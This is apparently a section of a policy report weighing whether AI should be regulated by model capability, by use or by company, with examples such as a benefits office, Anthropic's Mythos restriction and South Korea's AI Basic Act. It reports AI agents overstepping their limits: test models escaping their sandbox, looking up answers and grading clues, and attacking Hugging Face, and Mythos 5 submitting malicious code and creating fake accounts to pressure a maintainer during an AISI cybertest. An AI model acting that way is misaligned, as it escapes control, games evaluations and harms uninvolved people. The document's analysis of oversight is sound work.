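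California's agencies could also measure how well their officers check drafts, because they have to keep the first draft, a record of the footage it was based on, and the signed report. A reviewer could watch the recordings for a few hundred randomly chosen reports, then count the errors in the drafts and how many of them the officers corrected, which would give e and c. The same check on reports that officers wrote themselves would give h.

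## The arguments for regulating models, uses or companies

People who argue over whether capability or real-world effect should be the criterion often have different harms in mind. A rule that makes a benefits office record its reasons before asking a model to draft a letter governs how the office uses the model, but does nothing about a stranger who uses the same model to break into the office's network. A rule on models could address the break-in, but would do little about a bad letter. People also disagree about who can best prevent a given harm, whether the company that trains the model, the organization that uses it, or someone further along.

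### The case for regulating use

The title of an IEEE Spectrum article, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, sums up one side of the debate. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, explain why safety depends on the setting in which a model is used. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks people into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a project deadline. The harmful content is on the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a developer could reliably stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing any emails.

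They consider email scanners and lists of blocked sites better defences, because these work whether a person or a model wrote the message. Similarly, they argue, a model that never stated a falsehood could still aid disinformation, since a propagandist could have it summarize real news stories and then add the misleading context.

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim more than the title suggests. They accept that developers should train models to refuse to produce content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material. Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also think studying models makes sense where people rely too much on flawed legal or medical advice. That exception matters for the benefits office, where a case handler can trust a wrong answer from the rule search without misusing it.

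Another argument is that the law already governs conduct. The venture capital firm a16z compares AI to a hammer: the law punishes someone who uses one to hurt a person, but has no separate rules for how companies make hammers. Fraud is a crime with or without AI, and someone whose claim is wrongly refused can appeal whether a person or an AI system drafted the refusal. The firm has a financial interest in this view because it invests in technology start-ups, but that has no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

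Regulating uses works best when the victim knows what happened and can find the person responsible. A claimant who never learns that an AI summary left out her best evidence cannot complain about it, and a prosecution after an attack on a hospital does little for the people harmed. Comparing AI to a hammer also favours regulating uses because it leaves out products such as cars and medicines. Governments regulate how companies make those, because a defect can injure many people who did nothing wrong.

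Supporters of use-based rules also argue that regulating models burdens harmless uses. A law that delays a model because it might help hackers also delays it for a clerk who wants to tidy meeting minutes. A rule on benefit decisions burdens only those who make them, at least in principle.

Use-based rules can cover a wide range of ordinary activities. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) discusses HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that made decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to such things as jobs, banking and health care. The bill defined a decision so broadly that it could include small choices made before the final one. A business might have needed an impact assessment to advertise a job on social media, because the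 platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, or even to draft the job description with a language model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan worry that such duties would discourage companies from using AI, or leave every decision about it to senior managers, although new technologies usually spread through experiments by more junior staff. *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* also endorses the view that rules based on use may sound friendlier to business but often have a far broader scope. These are fair criticisms of a badly drafted bill. Colorado's exclusions and Canada's graded duties are meant to avoid the same problem, though Colorado's exclusions create gaps.

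In the most recent version of the argument, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organizational change will do more to determine how society changes. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. If they are right, an authority that monitors only the models will learn little about when and where AI will affect people.

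They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which limits what controlling the models can achieve. They therefore call for resilience, a society's ability to withstand misuse and failures, which they consider the most neglected defence. But they want a broad set of defences that includes work on the models themselves, so they don't simply favour the effect criterion. Howell (2026) similarly argues in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that managing risk in the industries that apply AI matters as much as managing the risks of frontier models, and that developers can't be expected to do it alone.

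### The case for regulating models

A law that regulates AI by use has to name the uses it covers. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee said that nobody can count the full range of uses of a tool like ChatGPT, and that for the more extreme risks, regulating them one by one is a losing game of "whac-a-mole" (openparliament.ca). A list of regulated uses like the EU's also wouldn't stop a criminal who wants to attack a water company, because he doesn't intend to comply with the law.

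The best reason to regulate some capabilities directly is probably that rules on use bind only those who want to stay within the law, such as a benefits office or a bank. For people who don't, the remaining options are to punish them afterwards, strengthen their targets in advance, or limit what the available models will do for them. The last option requires developers to act, which is practical as long as few companies can build the most advanced models. Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number in the United States at five to ten.

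Some tests also require access that only the developer has or can grant. The developer can examine the model before adding safeguards, train it further to see what it could do, and check how it behaved during training. The benefits office can test summaries of its own files, but it cannot find out whether a model would deceive its users in rare circumstances. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that training, not use, produces such tendencies, and that the user may be the victim. It would therefore make little sense to require users to guard against blackmail by their own software.

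*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, agrees with many of their points but rejects their general claim. It argues that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting. That seems right. Although the phishing example shows that a model can't recognize a bad purpose behind an innocent request, a model able to break into well-protected computers could still be more dangerous than one that can't.

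Some harms occur before anybody uses the product. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) describe an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing models on cybersecurity challenges. Instead of solving the problems, the models looked for the answers online and for clues to how the test was graded. They broke out of their isolated computer environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to MacCarthy and Beier, the models involved in that summer's incidents had not been released to the public.

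A use-based rule would hardly cover this, since there was no customer and no decision about anyone. Many rules on models would also have applied too late, because a duty that begins when a company releases a model doesn't cover the months of testing before. The EU's AI Act excludes most research, testing and development before release, except for tests in real-world conditions. California's SB 53 goes further, because it requires a large developer's published framework to address catastrophic risks from internal use of its models.

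MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the development of scientific protocols for AI research. They doubt that companies will hold back on their own. Anthropic's chief executive has called for slowing the development of new abilities until methods of control catch up, but a company that slows down alone may fall permanently behind. A legal duty would at least apply to its domestic competitors too.

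Choosing what triggers the duty is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if a law applied only to models with proven dangerous properties, developers would have a reason not to look for those properties. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a similar problem with voluntary tests. A developer that tests its own model by building the best possible hacking tool from it may find a danger it can't fix, and would then have to either release the model knowing of the danger or withhold it. They recommend that outside parties lead such tests.

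### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic chose not to release Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it had finished. Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Anthropic considered the model's cybersecurity abilities so strong that the software industry needed time to prepare. The model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model's abilities, the first time it had published such an account without offering the model for sale.

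Anthropic gave selected organizations access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could repair their software before others had similar tools. According to WaveSpeed, a software vendor, the organizations include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation.

The restriction closely followed the capability criterion. Anthropic restricted the model for every purpose because of what it could do, before any customer had done anything with it. According to WaveSpeed, the model scored 97.6% on problems from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 42.3% for Anthropic's previous best model, but mathematicians with no interest in hacking had to do without it too. Critics of model-based rules complain about this burden on harmless uses, though here it seems reasonable in exchange for a few months of repairs.

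Anthropic restricted the model because of its capability but granted exceptions according to intended use. Its partners got access because they wanted to secure software, and a company that wanted the model for marketing would presumably have been refused.

The episode gives some support to both sides. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that openly released models added little risk in the automated detection of software flaws. Two years later, that was no longer a safe assumption about the best models. But they had also recommended testing models for early warning and then building defences elsewhere. Glasswing roughly followed that approach, in that testing the model provided the warning and repairs to browsers and operating systems provided the protection.

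It is uncertain how much danger the restriction averted. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The restriction was also short. Anthropic had said it didn't plan to release this model generally but eventually wanted users to be able to "safely deploy Mythos-class models at scale". On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model, so Anthropic was now restricting individual requests rather than the whole model.

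The greatest weakness of this as a form of oversight is that Anthropic alone chose the test, the threshold, the partners and the end date. Another developer with an equally capable model could have released it the same week. Anthropic's own practice changed within months. In September, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that the company had for the first time released a model without giving it to the institute for testing. A law could make such tests compulsory, but it would need a trigger that applies before release, and training compute has considerable weaknesses as a trigger.

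### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose to avoid much of this by regulating neither models nor uses but the companies at the frontier. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on broad AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration, and a law could count spending on computation instead. (Ball wrote the paper with Ramakrishnan before he joined the White House science office.)

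Supporters of regulating companies compare drugs with banks. Nothing a drug company does after shipping a pill will normally make that pill more dangerous, so it makes sense to approve each drug. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank manages its affairs badly, so regulators supervise the whole bank. These supporters think advanced AI is more like banking because the developer keeps changing its models, their safeguards and the software around them.

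Some dangers come from a developer's practices or its combination of models rather than from any single model. A rival state might steal a valuable training method because the developer guarded it poorly, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan also imagine a developer with one highly capable model that lacks knowledge of dangerous pathogens and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own tests, but someone with access to both could do serious harm.

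Regulating companies also avoids the need to define a new model. Developers constantly alter their models, by training them a little more or connecting them to other software, and a law that requires a report on every new model has to specify which changes count. A company could instead report at fixed intervals on any dangerous abilities it has discovered, and separately before a major decision likely to increase the risk. Companies' duties could range from simple disclosure to the constant inspections that nuclear power stations face. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose among these, partly because they may disagree.

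One objection to regulating companies by their spending is that a company could split that spending among subsidiaries. Supporters of this approach reply that courts and banking regulators have long experience with such tactics, and that they would be easy to spot among so few firms. Their reply is convincing, and California's SB 53 already counts affiliates' revenue together.

Spending also seems a better measure than SB 53's revenue condition. A new laboratory might raise $3 billion and spend most of it on training before selling anything. It would be exempt from California's heaviest duties but covered by Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger.

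The more serious objection is that dangerous abilities spread to companies that spend much less. If a model two years behind the frontier can help make a biological weapon, its developer may be a small firm, or a group that improved a freely available model. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They suggest protecting critical infrastructure, and think strict limits on possessing models might become necessary but would threaten personal liberty. Even then, they still want oversight of the largest developers, because new kinds of danger would probably appear at those companies first.

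Their proposal isn't meant to cover the benefits office. They set aside narrow systems, such as those that process insurance claims, and accept that some rules on use may be justified. Supervising a model's developer might reveal that the model invents facts more often than it used to, but not that one office has stopped reading the files.

### When a drafting tool can send its drafts

So far, the benefits office's drafting tool has only produced text. If the office now allows it to post letters and update payment records, the tool becomes an agent, but its model and the company that made it stay the same. The change therefore does not affect whether the tool falls under oversight under a capability criterion based on training compute or a criterion based on the developer's size.

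Claimants, however, are worse off without the case handler. In the earlier invented example, the case handler's checks reduced the share of letters with a serious error from 6% to 4%. If the office sends 20,000 letters a year, removing those checks raises the number of letters with serious errors from 800 to 1,200, and some of the 1,200 now stop a payment automatically.

An effect criterion should capture this, depending on its wording. Colorado's exclusion for drafting tools probably no longer applies once nobody reviews the letters. Under the EU's combined-systems rule, the agent's steps would be assessed together. But a provider that sold the product as a writing assistant may not know that a customer has connected it to a payment system, which might take an administrator a few minutes.

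Agents also make more separate choices than a tool that answers one request. Suppose an agent takes 30 steps to process a claim, and each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing something the office would not have allowed. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such action per claim is:

1 − 0.999^30 ≈ 3%

This would affect about 600 of 20,000 claims. It would make more sense for the office to ask for a person's approval only before actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending a refusal or stopping a payment, than before every step. Approving every step would mean 600,000 approvals a year, and research on automation bias suggests that people would be unlikely to read them.

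An article in Fortune (2026) argues against relying on tests before release for such systems, because a tester would have to foresee every task, tool and setting, including tools that don't exist yet. The article proposes continuous evaluation in real use, modelled on how drivers and doctors are regulated. This would catch the office's new connection to the payment system, which a test of the model couldn't. But continuous evaluation finds many problems only after they have affected someone. The comparison with drivers is also limited because a faulty agent, unlike a bad driver, may be working in a thousand offices at once.

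### A test that affected people outside it

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well agents could carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off.

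Some agents went beyond the simulation. In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker reports that the institute tested seven models in 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the intended scope, spread over ten runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

AISI (2026) reports that in the most severe case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no harm to anyone.

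The 21% figure is weak evidence of how often agents do such things in ordinary work. The institute was testing the limits of what the models could do, some of its instructions were misconfigured, and it had no dedicated system for monitoring the test as it ran. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Stokel-Walker that "you ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She sees a more immediate danger in people giving capable agents the means to do damage. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation organization Apollo Research, put more weight on agents repeatedly choosing routes their operators hadn't authorized. He noted that developers have enormous financial reasons to prevent this but haven't managed to.

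Mitchell's reading favours rules on how people set up and supervise agents, and Hobbhahn's favours rules on models. The institute's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), gives Hobbhahn some support. The researchers replayed the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

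If the problem had come only from a badly configured test, a fresh simulation would probably have shown less of it. But Mitchell is right that the setup mattered, since an agent without internet access couldn't have contacted the maintainer. The institute has since tightened its security and monitoring, which required no change to any model.

The effect criterion, as most laws define it, doesn't fit the maintainer's case well. The maintainer wasn't a user, and the agent's task wasn't to decide anything about anyone, so neither a list of intended purposes nor a test of material influence on a decision would have covered this person. The four parts of real-world effect don't fit well either, because they start from an output the tool was supposed to produce.

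An office agent could do something similar on a smaller scale. If a manager told it to reduce the backlog of claims, it might close every claim whose claimant hadn't answered a letter within a week. The backlog would shrink, and the manager might not notice the problem until claimants appealed. Nobody would have classified the agent as a system that refuses claims, because nobody had given it that job.

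AISI adds that such failures matter more as people let models work on long tasks without supervision. For these tasks, an authority has to consider both what an agent is for and what it could reach if it went wrong.

### Separate scales for generality and power to act

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, rates AI agents on four scales: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Generality is the range of tasks an agent can perform. Efficacy is its power to affect its surroundings, which depends on how much control it has over them and whether they are simulated, reached through an intermediary, or physical.

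Keeping generality and efficacy apart helps because they often differ. The ratings below are rough illustrations and not theirs:

| System | Generality | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving taxi | Low | High |
| Chatbot that only answers questions | High | Low |
| The office's drafting tool, with a person who sends the letters | High | Low |
| The same tool with access to post and payments | High | Fairly high |

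The last two rows have the same model. A capability criterion that measures breadth can't distinguish them, whereas a scale for efficacy can.

Efficacy also differs from real-world effect as this debate usually understands it. It is what an agent could change, not what it has changed, so in that sense it is a capability. But it is a property of the system and its permissions, not of the trained model. An inspector could estimate it before the agent goes live from a list of the accounts, databases and tools the agent can use.

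The AISI incident shows how such a list can mislead. The agents had internet access for their task, and Mythos 5 used it to create accounts that nobody had planned for. An accurate rating would have to include what an agent can obtain with its permissions. That is hard to limit in writing for an agent with open internet access, so the office would do better to allow only the few addresses the agent needs.

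### Laws that use both criteria

South Korea has put a capability criterion and an effect criterion into a single law. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has one set of duties for systems trained with a very large amount of computation and another for "high-impact" AI:

| | Large-scale training | High-impact AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute of at least 10^26 operations, a figure set by decree | Use in a listed field, with a possible significant effect on life, safety or basic rights |
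| Main duties | Identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and monitor and respond to safety incidents | Manage risks, explain results as far as technically possible, protect users, ensure human supervision and keep records |

The listed fields include health care, energy, hiring, loans, and public bodies' decisions about eligibility for public services. A business must check in advance whether its AI is high-impact, and can ask the science ministry to confirm its conclusion. The Act also requires businesses to tell users beforehand if a product relies on high-impact or generative AI, so even a harmless drafting tool may be subject to that one requirement.

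The benefits office's automated batch would be a clear candidate for the high-impact duties if the office counts as an AI business under the Act. Training the 405-billion-parameter model behind it took about a third of the computation that triggers South Korea's duties for large-scale training, so those duties wouldn't apply, although the model is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The claimant would lose little by this, because the high-impact duties don't depend on the model's size.

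The duties on large-scale training and the high-impact duties deal with different failures. If a larger model turns out to be good at breaking into networks, the training duties apply wherever people use it, including in fields the law doesn't list. If a small model refuses valid claims, the high-impact duties apply because it is used to decide claims. Legislators can therefore set the compute threshold high without leaving claimants unprotected.

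The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. That amount would barely affect a large developer, unlike an EU fine based on the company's worldwide turnover.

The EU's AI Act similarly separates models from systems. It links the two by requiring model providers to inform the companies that build on their models, which need the information to meet their own duties if their products are high-risk. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) make the related recommendation that policymakers govern general-purpose AI through constraints across the whole ecosystem around it.

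Information also has to flow from the organisations that use a model to its developer. If fifty benefits offices notice that a new version of a model leaves more facts out of its summaries, only the developer can fix the problem for all of them at once. An incident report that stays with a national benefits authority won't lead to that fix.

A law that combines a threshold for models with a list of regulated uses can still miss an agent that runs on a mid-sized model but has wide permissions. A company might let such an agent manage its orders, with access to email, a bank account and the open internet. The model would fall below the threshold and ordering supplies would not be a listed use, yet the agent could send money to the wrong people or harass a supplier. Lawmakers could close this gap with a third trigger based on permissions. For example, they could require logs, spending limits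 and a way to stop the agent whenever it can make payments or contact strangers without a person's approval. That would cover many ordinary business tools, so the requirements would have to be light.
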